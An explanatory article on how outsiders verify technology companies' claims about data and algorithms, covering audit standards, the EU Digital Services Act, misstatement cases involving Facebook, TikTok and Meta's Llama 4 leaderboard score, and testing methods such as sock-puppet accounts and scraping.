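# How Outsiders Can Verify Technology Companies' Claims About Their Data and Algorithms

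## What does it mean to check a company's claim about its data or algorithms?

Technology companies make factual claims about things only they can see, such as how many posts they removed, what data they hold about a person, how a recommendation system ranks videos, or how an AI model scored in a safety test. Verifying a claim means using evidence the company does not control to establish whether it is true. Regulators, auditors and researchers all do this work, with different legal powers and very different access to the company. They take much of their vocabulary from financial auditing. In the European Union, they also work under the 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to submit to outside checks.

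Meta, for example, said in its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) that it acted on 17.4 million items of hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, and that it found 95.9% of them before any user reported them. To test the 95.9%, an outsider needs the definition behind it, the full set of records, the method of any sampling, and some way to notice what the records leave out.

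According to Meta's *Proactive rate*, the company calculates this rate by dividing the number of items it found and acted on before a user reported them by the number of all items it acted on. "Acting on" includes covering a photo with a warning, so the figure is not a removal rate. If a user reports a whole Page and a reviewer then finds a bad post on it, the post counts as Meta's own find unless someone had reported that post too. The wording also differs between versions. The 2022 document counts items Meta "found and flagged" before a report, while the web page, updated in 2023, has "found and actioned". A post that software flags on Monday, a user reports on Tuesday and a reviewer removes on Wednesday counts under the first wording but not under the second. Meta may have meant the same thing both times, but anyone recomputing the rate would need to know which rule it applied.

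The calculation leaves out posts that Meta missed. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 hateful posts. One acts on 100 of them and found 95 of those itself, a rate of 95%. The other acts on 900 and found 720 of those itself, a rate of 80%. The first has the better rate but leaves 900 hateful posts up. Meta has acknowledged this problem. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), writing as the company's head of integrity, said that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating posts. Meta estimated the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook in that last quarter of 2021 at 0.02% to 0.03%, or two to three views in every 10,000.

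Prevalence has to be estimated from a sample, since nobody can review every view. Meta has at least two people label each item in its sample and brings in a third when they disagree. Violations are so rare that the reliability of the result depends on how the sample is designed. At 2.5 violating views per 10,000, a simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain none about one time in twelve. The sample also leaves out some languages and some parts of the apps. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help to measure prevalence in the next reports, so a later rise or fall might come partly from the change in method.

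Omissions are the hardest problem to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta's log lacked half of the hate speech that users had reported first. The published figures put about 700,000 items in that group, so another 700,000 would be missing, and the true rate would be about 92%. Recalculating the rate from the log would never reveal the gap, but evidence from elsewhere could. If users had kept notes of twenty reports that led to a removal, and the gaps fell at random, the chance of finding all twenty in the log would be about one in a million. Omissions can also occur without bad faith. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company revised two quarters of Instagram figures because it had left out comments it had restored.

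### Four kinds of claim

Before testing a claim, a checker has to establish exactly what it means. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as a comparison of evidence with a specified claim, for a stated part of the system, by stated criteria. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check this way. Claims that are specific enough fall into roughly four kinds, each of which needs different evidence.

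Some claims concern the data a company holds or uses, such as a claim that it deleted a customer's location history or never trained a model on private messages. Many of these are claims that something is absent, so they are easier to disprove than to prove. One surviving copy disproves a claim of deletion, but finding nothing in ten databases doesn't prove it, because there may be an eleventh. The checker therefore needs a reliable list of where the company stores data, as well as access to those places.

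Claims about how an algorithm behaves are easier to test from outside. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Getting under the hood of big tech* (2022) describes how The Markup, a news organisation, used its own monitoring tool to find that Facebook was still recommending health groups after committing to stop. A few clear cases are enough to refute a company's claim that it has stopped doing something, but estimating how often it happens takes much more evidence, because a personalised service shows different things to different people.

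A third kind of claim concerns internal procedures, such as Meta's statement that at least two people review every sampled item. Nobody can check this by using Facebook, because the evidence is in work logs and the memories of staff.

Companies also make claims about safety test results. A developer might state that an image classifier maintains a required accuracy when a given amount of noise is added to the pictures. A checker can repeat this test, provided they have the same version of the system, the same test items and the same scoring rules. Repeating it does not show whether the company ran ten tests and published only the best one, which is again a problem of omission.

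Companies' statements often combine more than one kind of claim. Meta's 95.9% figure describes how detection software behaves, but Meta computed it from stored data that its own labelling procedure had produced.

### Who checks, and what they can see

Regulators can use the law to compel companies to answer their questions. An appointed auditor works under a contract, usually with the company it examines, and issues a formal opinion. Researchers, here including journalists and campaigners as well as academics, choose their own questions and publish what they find. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, classifies these checks by how independent the checker is of the company. A company examining itself conducts a first-party audit, an outside firm it commissions conducts a second-party audit, and anyone acting independently of the company conducts a third-party audit.

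Outsiders who check a company's claims have different kinds of access. Anyone can collect public data, such as visible posts, advertisements and the company's own reports. Black-box access lets them only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the code, the model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or other internal workings. Specialists in AI auditing call access to internal records and staff interviews "outside-the-box" access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes training data, logs and documentation in this category, as well as source code, and treats it as separate from the black-to-white scale. The separation makes sense because an auditor can't learn from a model's full weights whether managers saw a failed test, or from all the company's memos how the model will respond to a new question.

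More independent auditors tend to have less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how outside researchers often have only black-box access while a company's own teams may see everything, though outsiders do catch behaviour in real use that controlled tests miss. *Access Denied* (2025) adds that auditors with limited data are vulnerable to attacks on their methods and to corporate retaliation. Outside evaluators still depend largely on the developer's consent at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

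Generous access can also mislead an auditor if the company builds what the auditor sees. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits under the DSA, includes errors and omissions in a testing environment that the company supplies in its definition of a misstatement.

### Transparency is not verification

A transparency report is a company's own account of its conduct, and it can be wrong even if it is regular and detailed. Wagner and Kuklis (2021), in *Establishing Auditing Intermediaries to Verify Platform Data*, argued that European regulators were basing policy on such unchecked material. They pointed out that companies also chose the reporting categories, and so shaped what the public could argue about. Legal reporting duties had not solved the problem, since Germany had fined Facebook €2 million for misreporting under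 its law on illegal online content.

Wagner and Kuklis modelled their proposal on financial auditing, in which regulators rely on auditors to examine a firm's books rather than taking its word for its profits. They proposed an "auditing intermediary" that would check platform data on request and pass the verified result to whichever authority had a legal right to it. If one body did this instead of every regulator separately, fewer people would see private data, and the company would need to provide fewer points of access to its systems. A regulator would get the answer to its question without seeing data outside its mandate. The company would answer only once, which saves work and makes it harder to give two authorities conflicting answers. Regulators in small or poor countries would get evidence they could never gather alone. Strict limits on later jobs in the industry would also need to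 apply only to a small staff.

One proposal compares the work to checks on banks' defences against money laundering, where auditors study a bank's procedures and leave most individual transactions alone. Auditors of a platform would examine how the company produces its reports, reproduce some of the figures and spot-check others, without access to everything. This protects privacy and keeps costs down, but a company can follow a procedure and still get the answer wrong, or describe a procedure that it does not follow. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) illustrates the second risk. An outside expert group judged the company's accuracy checks well designed "if executed as described", but a review of the design could not establish whether Facebook had executed them that way.

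The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect in other ways. Accountants share rules on what counts as revenue, whereas Wagner and Kuklis conceded that platforms had no common standard for reporting on content. A financial auditor can also ask a bank to confirm a balance, but no comparable outside party holds a copy of a platform's moderation log.

They developed the plan with Martin Husovec and Eliška Pírková in Verfassungsblog's *The next step towards auditing intermediaries* (2022). The body would verify company reports, make access cheaper for researchers and compliance cheaper for firms, and limit the personal information in each data release to what the recipient needed. The four wanted the body to be public, and argued that the audits in the draft DSA would also have to be public to succeed. EU lawmakers chose instead to have platforms hire their own auditors.

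### How sure an auditor has to be

Auditors can give reasonable assurance or the weaker limited assurance, and the difference is easy to miss in their wording. The usual definitions come from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states that, in the auditor's opinion, the figure is materially correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the figure is materially wrong. An auditor who looked in few places could honestly make a limited-assurance statement. "Materially" excludes errors too small to matter to a user of the information. Omissions, intentional or not, count as misstatements under both kinds of assurance.

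The DSA rules require reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as "high but not absolute". To reach that level, auditors estimate how prone the service is to breaches, how likely the company's own controls are to let an error through, and how likely the auditors are to miss it. Where the controls are weak, auditors must combine several methods of testing. They may sample, but they must justify the sample's size and method. On a personalised service, they must also consider whether the sample covers the different groups of users.

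Meta voluntarily commissioned an examination of this strength, covering its 95.9% figure, before the DSA existed. In May 2022, the accounting firm EY gave reasonable assurance that Meta had suitable controls and had calculated its figures by its stated criteria. EY expressly gave no opinion on whether Meta had identified or labelled violating posts correctly. Its opinion therefore supports the division behind the 95.9%, which would be right even if reviewers had mistaken satire for hate speech a million times. The scope of any audit opinion matters at least as much as its strength.

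### The Digital Services Act in outline

The DSA covers online platforms of every size, but its strictest duties apply only to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) counted 28 such services at the end of August 2026. The three newest have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The text of the act, published by the Council of the European Union, provides four ways to obtain information. Very large services must issue transparency reports at least every six months and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under Article 40(4), they must also give data to vetted researchers, whom a national authority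 approves to study risks to society such as the spread of illegal content. The Commission can also demand information, inspect premises, and order access to databases and algorithms, along with explanations of them. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Why some secrecy is legitimate

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this material closed. A moderation log contains posts that people deleted and accusations that may be false, and EU privacy law restricts who may receive them. Attackers could also exploit any interface built for outsiders. Some details stop being useful once they are public. Meta's software removes a post automatically only above a high threshold of confidence, and anyone who knew the exact threshold could write posts that fall just below it. Competitors would like to copy ranking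 systems. Checks also cost money, which burdens smaller firms most. Wagner and Kuklis added that a government with unlimited access to a platform could use it against its own citizens.

Most of these reasons concern who sees the material and under what conditions, and the DSA treats them that way. A platform may cut confidential passages from a published audit report, but must send the complete version to the authorities and explain the cuts. If it objects to a researcher's request because of trade secrets or security, it has 15 days to ask for a change to the request and must propose another way to supply suitable data. The objection is itself a company claim that outsiders cannot easily test, and the national authority has 15 days to rule on it.

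## How have company claims turned out to be wrong?

Large technology companies have given regulators wrong information about basic facts, such as the country where they stored users' data. Two well-documented cases involve Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, and two involve TikTok. In three of the four, the company was answering a regulator and was legally required to be accurate.

### Matching Facebook and WhatsApp accounts

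In 2014, Facebook wrongly told the European Commission that it could not reliably match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts. Facebook needed the Commission's approval to buy WhatsApp, and the Commission asked about matching because linking the accounts might have strengthened Facebook's position in advertising or social networking. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), matching was already technically possible and Facebook staff knew it, but Facebook wrote in the form notifying the deal that it would be "unable to establish reliable automated matching". It repeated this in September 2014 in reply to a written question, and the Commission approved the purchase ten days later.

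Accounts of how this came out, such as Fortune (2016), usually begin with WhatsApp's announcement in August 2016 that it would share some users' phone numbers with Facebook. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* points out that the change could work only if Facebook could link the profiles automatically and reliably.

But the Commission had started asking questions earlier. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, written by the official who checks that companies are treated fairly in proceedings, lists a paper about planned product improvements that Facebook itself sent on 30 June 2016. These improvements relied on a form of matching "that was not widely available in 2014", which is a much weaker claim than that Facebook had been unable to do it. Four weeks later the Commission demanded information and told Facebook that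 its 2014 answers might have been misleading. By mid-August the Commission had internal company documents.

The Commission brought formal charges that December and fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017, two years and nine months after the original statement. The law allowed a fine of up to 1% of the company's turnover. This was the first fine for misleading information under the merger rules of 2004. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) notes that the drug maker Sanofi had paid €50,000 under the older rules in 1999.

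The approval stood because the Commission had also assessed the deal in 2014 assuming that Facebook could match accounts, and had found no harm to competition even then. This is a sensible precaution when a regulator can't check a claim, but it only helps if the decision would be the same either way.

### European data on servers in China

In September 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads enforcement of EU privacy law against TikTok, opened an inquiry into the company's transfers of European users' data to China. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it stored no such data on servers in China and that staff there could only view data stored elsewhere. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that this had been wrong. TikTok had told it in April that some European data had been stored on servers in China, which the company had discovered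 in February.

The location of the servers mattered to TikTok's legal defence. According to the Data Protection Commission's summary of its decision (DPC, 2025), TikTok argued that Chinese authorities had no lawful power to make anyone hand over data stored outside China, which could not apply to data stored inside China. The delay also mattered, because the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other European privacy authorities on 21 February 2025, and they raised no objection to a draft that dealt only with remote viewing.

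The final decision, on 30 April 2025, fined TikTok €485 million for letting staff in China view the data without showing that it had protection equivalent to the EU's, and €45 million for a privacy policy that had not told users about this. None of the €530 million total was for the false statement. In July 2025, the Data Protection Commission announced a second inquiry, into the storage itself (*DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers*, 2025). That inquiry also covers TikTok's duty to cooperate with the regulator, so a penalty for the false statement is still possible.

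TikTok appealed against the first decision. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law (Mulcahy, 2026, *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*). But the law firm Arthur Cox (2026) reports that the court set aside the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider them. The DPC had refused to look at one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law, and had not explained why the company's newer safeguards made no difference.

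The court ruled that a regulator may examine a company's own assessment of whether data is safe abroad and ask "whether it in fact demonstrates what it purports to demonstrate". It rejected TikTok's argument that a company need only satisfy itself that the data is safe. If the assessment has a gap, the company has failed in its duty, and the regulator can conclude this without first carrying out its own study of Chinese law.

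The consequences for TikTok have come slowly. Irish courts allowed the transfers to continue during the appeal, as RTÉ reported, and Mulcahy dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June 2026. Irish privacy fines become payable only once a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the DPC's fines on all companies at about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million had been paid by late September. TikTok can therefore have paid at most about €20 million of its €530 million in fines by then.

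### Figures on parental controls

In TikTok's other, smaller case, the British communications regulator Ofcom was preparing a report on how video platforms protect children and asked the company how many people used Family Pairing, its parental controls. TikTok supplied figures on 4 September 2023. On 1 December it told Ofcom that they were inaccurate and that it was still investigating the cause.

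Ofcom's *TikTok fined £1.875m for providing inaccurate data on safety controls* (2024) criticises TikTok for having too few checks on data before it went to the regulator. After finding the mistake, TikTok waited more than three weeks to tell Ofcom, although it knew that Ofcom was about to publish its report. Ofcom had to remove the details on how well the controls worked, so parents did not get information they might have used to choose an app. TikTok provided accurate but incomplete figures in March 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline.

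The fine would have been £2.5 million if TikTok had not accepted the findings and settled. Ofcom's announcement gives neither the wrong figures nor the right ones, so readers can't tell from it whether TikTok had overstated or understated how popular its parental controls were. The difference matters because an error in the company's favour is more suspicious than one against it.

### A special model on a public leaderboard

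Meta made its claim about Llama 4, a family of AI models, to the public, with no regulator involved. When it released the models for download on 5 April 2025, Meta said in the launch announcement that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place.

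Meta had earned the score with an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. A note on a chart in the announcement described this version as optimised for conversation. Outside researchers spotted the note within a day or so, and also noticed that the leaderboard version gave longer answers than the downloadable one and filled them with emojis. LMArena then said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules. About a week after the launch, it tested the ordinary version, which came 32nd.

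Nobody fined Meta, but the company lost some credibility with developers, who had been choosing a model partly based on a different model's score.

### How the false claims came to light

TikTok reported both of its own errors. Newsday quoted the company as saying that its teams had "proactively discovered this issue" of data on Chinese servers through monitoring introduced under Project Clover, a programme to keep European data in Europe. TikTok said it had promptly deleted a "minimal amount" of data and told the regulator. If that is right, the company's internal controls found data that the official inquiry had missed. The DPC had by then been investigating TikTok's transfers to China for almost three and a half years. It is hard to say how big a failure this was, because the DPC's summary does not give the date the storage began.

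A company's own correction is valuable because its staff can search systems that no outsider can reach. But the company also controls what the correction says. TikTok reported how much data was on the servers and that the data had been deleted, and someone would need to check both claims. It probably mattered that TikTok owed a regulator accurate answers in both cases, and that the regulator was about to publish something that relied on them. A company that finds a mistake in an old blog post has much less reason to announce it.

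The Facebook case depended on a regulator following up on a clue in Facebook's June 2016 paper about new products. The Commission had to compare the paper with what the company had written almost two years earlier, then use its legal powers to get internal documents. WhatsApp's public announcement would probably have exposed the contradiction anyway, because Facebook could hardly start using the matching without revealing that it could do it. A false statement about something that never becomes a visible product might go undetected for much longer.

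Outsiders exposed the Llama 4 discrepancy within days because Meta had released the model, so anyone could compare it with the one on the leaderboard. Outside measurements also showed that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the official test, and an academic found the fault in a dataset that Facebook had supplied to researchers. In each case, someone could check the company's version against a second source. TikTok's users had no such way to check where the company stored their data, because the app looks the same wherever the servers are.

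Leaks have exposed some of the most serious problems, though none of the four cases came from one. A former employee of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, helped reveal how it had obtained Facebook users' data. Facebook's outside privacy assessments had missed this. Insiders can show what a company knew, which is usually the hardest thing for an outsider to establish. But they choose which documents to take, so a leak may leave out documents that would explain the rest.

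### Error or deception

A false statement is deceptive if the people responsible for it knew that it was false or would mislead. Regulators seldom have to decide whether they knew. European merger law sets the same maximum fine for misleading the Commission intentionally or negligently. The Commission's charges against Facebook left open which of the two had occurred, and its final decision called the company's conduct "at least negligent", which does not rule out intent.

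Facebook said that its errors were unintentional. In March 2017 it admitted negligence as part of a cooperation procedure, on conditions that it set out in the same document, and the Commission counted the cooperation in its favour when setting the fine. That admission is therefore weak evidence of what happened in 2014. The finding that staff knew about the matching is stronger evidence, but the engineers who knew may not have been the people who filled in the form. However, the Commission also found that Facebook understood why the question mattered, which gave it every reason to ask its engineers before answering, so the evidence supports at least negligence.

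TikTok's two cases look more like error, at least at the start. In the Irish case, it volunteered a fact that damaged its own defence, shortly before a decision it was bound to contest. Its conduct after finding the mistakes is harder to excuse. It waited more than three weeks to tell Ofcom, and between one and three months to tell the DPC. A company may reasonably want to understand a fault before reporting it, but TikTok could have sent a one-line warning that the earlier answer was unreliable. That would have given Ofcom more time to change its plans and the DPC more time to reconsider its draft. TikTok's public response to the Irish decision was also selective. Grahn (2025), in *Our Response to the Irish Data Protection Commission Decision on Data Transfers*, wrote on the company's behalf that it had never given European data to the Chinese authorities, but did not mention that some of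 the data had been in China.

Meta's Llama 4 announcement was accurately worded and its score was genuine, but an ordinary reader would still have come away believing something false about the model on offer. Checking only whether each sentence was true would not have revealed the problem. Meta knew that the model it had submitted differed from the one on offer, and it disclosed this, though in a place where few readers would look. A spokesperson said that the company experimented with many custom versions. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on benchmark test questions.

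Punishing a company for an error it has reported may discourage others from reporting theirs. Ofcom still fined TikTok, but gave significant weight to its self-report when setting the amount. That seems about right, because companies would have little reason to check their figures before sending them if reporting an error later gave them complete immunity.

### Why the known cases give no rate

We can't tell how often companies' claims are false from the number of known cases, because that number also depends on how many of the false claims somebody catches. Suppose that platforms made 1,000 checkable statements to regulators and that four were found to be false. The share of false statements would be 0.4% if regulators catch every false statement, but 40% if they catch only one in a hundred.

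For the same reason, a long period without cases does not by itself show that companies gave accurate information. The Commission went thirteen years under the 2004 merger rules without fining anyone for misleading information. Companies may have been careful in those years, or the Commission may rarely have compared their old answers with later events.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. A company with good internal monitoring will find more of its own errors than a careless one, so it may end up with a worse public record. Claims that outsiders can test are over-represented, as are claims by famous companies, because more people are willing to test those companies' claims.

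Even the number of claims is uncertain. The Commission treated Facebook's statement about matching as two infringements because it appeared in two documents. A transparency report may contain thousands of figures, and counting each as a claim would make almost any company look honest.

To estimate how often company claims are false, a checker would need to decide what counts as a claim, draw a random sample from a complete list of claims, and check every claim in the sample, even those nobody had reason to doubt. If all 300 claims in a sample proved true, the checker could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the claims on the list were false. This would be expensive, and checking claims like TikTok's about its servers would require access to the company's systems.

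## What can outsiders test without the company's cooperation?

Outsiders can test many claims about what a platform shows its users, because they can become users. They can open test accounts, copy public pages, collect data from volunteers, search the platform's ad library, or compare the company's publications with each other.

### Test accounts

A test account, or "sock puppet", is an account that a program operates as if it belonged to an ordinary person. Suppose a platform claims that a user's gender has no effect on how many dieting videos it recommends. A researcher can open two groups of accounts with the same age, location and viewing habits, one set to male and the other to female. The program then opens every feed at the same times and records the recommended videos. If one group gets clearly more dieting videos, the claim is false.

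When outsiders compare what a platform shows different accounts, it is hard to keep everything else equal. *You See It, They Don't* (2026) compared the comments that Instagram showed to four accounts, which posed as a man and a woman from each main US party. All four had the same date of birth and a gibberish username, and signalled their politics only by following politicians. But with only one account for each combination of gender and party, the study could not separate the effect of gender from the quirks of individual accounts.

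A test account's apparent location also matters. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used rented American home internet addresses, and TikTok banned one account that appeared to be outside the US. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, ran its accounts from computers inside the country. It used each account only once so that viewing history could not affect later runs.

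Researchers also need to check that the platform has detected the trait. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) gave 25 accounts a political leaning, then examined about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had detected it. It collected these recommendations without playing them, because watching a video can change later recommendations. Without this check, a finding of no difference could mean either that TikTok treats left and right alike or that it never detected the accounts' leanings.

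Accounts with different traits often also behave differently, so a tester can't tell whether the platform responded to the traits or the behaviour. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) addresses this by using AI agents to run the accounts. Researchers set each account's traits and behaviour separately, so they can change one while keeping the other fixed.

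*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises one of the larger tests, in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. They found that right-leaning accounts gained the most when X showed posts to people who did not follow the author. New accounts, which had no history for X to learn from, also received a feed that leaned right. The test is good evidence of what X showed but weaker evidence of why, because right-leaning posts may have attracted more replies and shares at the time. A ranking system that rewards replies and shares would have promoted those posts without any rule about politics.

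### How many observations a test needs

Any two samples differ a little by chance, so a tester needs enough observations to tell a real gap from luck. Suppose the tester wants to detect a rise in dieting videos from 10% of the feed in one group to 15% in the other. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For two shares p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of observations needed in each group is:

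n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p̄ at 12.5%, the two square roots are about 0.468 and 0.466, and n is about 686 observations in each group. The tester would expect roughly 69 dieting videos in one group and 103 in the other. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A rise from 10% to 11%, for example, takes about 14,750 observations in each group to detect.

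### What can go wrong

The 686 observations have to be independent, but videos in the same feed are not, because an account that gets one dieting video is likely to get more. Suppose the tester collects 49 videos from each of 14 accounts, and the correlation between videos in the same feed is 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (49 − 1) × 0.1, or 5.8, leaving the equivalent of about 118 independent ones. The chance of detecting the rise falls from 80% to about 21%. A tester who ignores this correlation will also report a difference about four times in ten when there is none.

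More videos from the same accounts would hardly help, because with this correlation, 14 accounts can never provide the equivalent of more than 140 independent videos. The tester needs more accounts, about 82 in each group with 49 videos per account.

Changes during the test can also produce a false result. If the male accounts run one week and the female accounts the next, a new diet trend could create the whole difference. Running both groups at once solves this, but testing a claim about change over time, such as a promise to recommend fewer dieting videos, requires comparing different dates. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) rebuilt earlier test-account studies, which took about nine person-months, and found that the results had changed significantly three years after the originals. New content could explain the change, but so could a new algorithm or policy, so an old test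 is weak evidence about today's feed.

Personalisation limits how well results from test accounts apply to real users. A real teenager has friends and years of viewing history, which a new test account lacks. A difference between accounts that are identical except for gender can refute the claim that gender has no effect, but it can't establish how many dieting videos real teenagers see. A platform might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently.

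### Is an AI provider serving the model it advertises?

The same statistics apply to companies that sell access to AI models. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises, and customers would see only the answers. If the developer has published the model's weights, a tester can run a genuine copy and send the same question many times to the copy and the paid service. If the genuine copy gives a particular answer 10% of the time and the substitute gives it 15% of the time, about 686 answers from each would probably reveal the substitution.

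Testers can get independent answers more easily here than on a social media feed, because each request can start a new conversation. Partial substitution is harder to detect. If the provider uses the cheaper model for a fifth of requests, the share rises from 10% to only 11%, and the tester needs about 14,750 answers from each. Testers can reduce this number by combining many different questions.

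Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University ran a more sophisticated version of this test in 2024 on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's published weights. This does not prove that the providers cheated, because they may have compressed the right model to run faster, added hidden instructions or used a different setting for randomness, all of which can change the answers. If a model's weights are secret, outsiders have no genuine copy to compare with, so they can only test whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

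### Copying public pages

Scraping means using a program to load web pages and save what they contain. Researchers don't need test accounts to scrape pages that are the same for everyone. For example, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) recorded r/popular, Reddit's public feed of trending posts, for 11 months.

Scraping can also test the data that platforms supply to researchers. Meta and TikTok offer this data through an API, an interface that lets a program request information. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe running test accounts during the 2024 US presidential and 2025 German federal elections. They saved every post that Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed sent to the accounts, along with the attached technical data. They then requested the same posts through the companies' APIs.

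Meta's API left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the people who posted them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political content. TikTok's website sent 186 data fields to the browser, but its API supplied only 32. Most of the fields missing from the two APIs recorded the platforms' own decisions, such as labels on posts they had moderated or shown to fewer people.

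The percentages come from what test accounts saw around two elections, so they may not hold for other feeds or other months. Still, a researcher who relied on the APIs alone could not have measured the gaps. Some gaps are defensible, since people who delete a post may not want a university to keep it. But removed posts are also the best evidence of how well a platform enforces its rules.

### Data from volunteers and advertising libraries

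Users can donate their own data to researchers. Some install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them. Others use their right under EU privacy law to request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and pass it on. Donated data reflects real histories and friendships, which test accounts can't imitate, but people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. A copy supplied by the company may also be incomplete, while an extension records the screen directly.

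Testers can request the data from their test accounts too. The team that repeated the TikTok studies examined data obtained under EU privacy law and found that TikTok's recommender may have ignored some of the accounts' deliberate actions. Following someone through the website did not seem to work, even for human users. A tester who didn't know this might have concluded that following someone doesn't affect the feed.

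Advertising libraries are searchable public records of the ads on a platform. Article 39 of the DSA requires the largest services to keep each ad in the library until a year after it last ran, and to provide an API. Researchers can test whether a library is complete by looking up ads that volunteers saw. If 20 out of 200 are missing, the library probably omits around a tenth of the ads shown to people like those volunteers.

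The companies haven't always made such checks easy. After preliminary findings against it in May 2025, TikTok made binding commitments to update its ad library faster and show each ad as it appeared in users' feeds, including the links, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Even a complete library would leave some claims untested, because it would not show how many harmful ads a platform's safeguards stopped. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* concluded in October 2026 that the Digital Services Act had so far failed to clarify how well platforms' measures against advertising harms work.

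### Comparing a company's own disclosures

Under the DSA, very large platforms publish totals of their moderation decisions in transparency reports and send a record of each decision to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Anyone can download the records, add them up for the same period and type of content, and compare the result with the platform's report.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* reviews studies that have made such comparisons. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database. X's reports also indicated some automation, but its database entries showed none. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers", a status that the DSA gives to expert organisations, before any organisation in the EU held it. Snapchat had apparently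 confused the legal status with its own programme of the same name.

Outsiders can tell from these contradictions that something is wrong, but not which document is wrong. The companies may have defined "automated" differently in the two documents. Some other mismatches could be due to the database's poor design. It has no separate field for action against a whole account, so platforms have to file such cases under "other".

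Agreement between the two sets of figures would prove less than a contradiction, because figures calculated from the same faulty log would match and both be wrong. The proposal therefore uses this comparison only to test whether the figures are consistent. Its test of accuracy would compare the database with the original posts and the platform's internal records, which requires access that outsiders don't normally have.

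### Contract bans and the NYU Ad Observatory

Most of these methods can breach a platform's terms of service. X's terms prohibited "crawling or scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent. Such a clause can stop a study even if the company never sues, because university ethics boards and academic journals are reluctant to approve work that breaks a contract.

The best-known dispute concerned New York University's Ad Observatory. Its volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why it had targeted them. The researchers could use these copies to check Facebook's own library of political ads. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to the library.

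Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After Cambridge Analytica, it had reason to worry about outsiders who gathered other people's data with only one user's consent. But the researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' private posts or information about their friends. An FTC official then wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research. The privacy risk was real in principle, but inspecting the code addressed it better than ending the project would have.

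### Article 40(12) and the fine against X

In the EU, Article 40(12) of the DSA now requires very large platforms to give some researchers access, without undue delay, to data that is publicly accessible on their service. Researchers qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can protect the data and need it for their project. They may use the data only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. Access to non-public data requires separate approval under Article 40(4).

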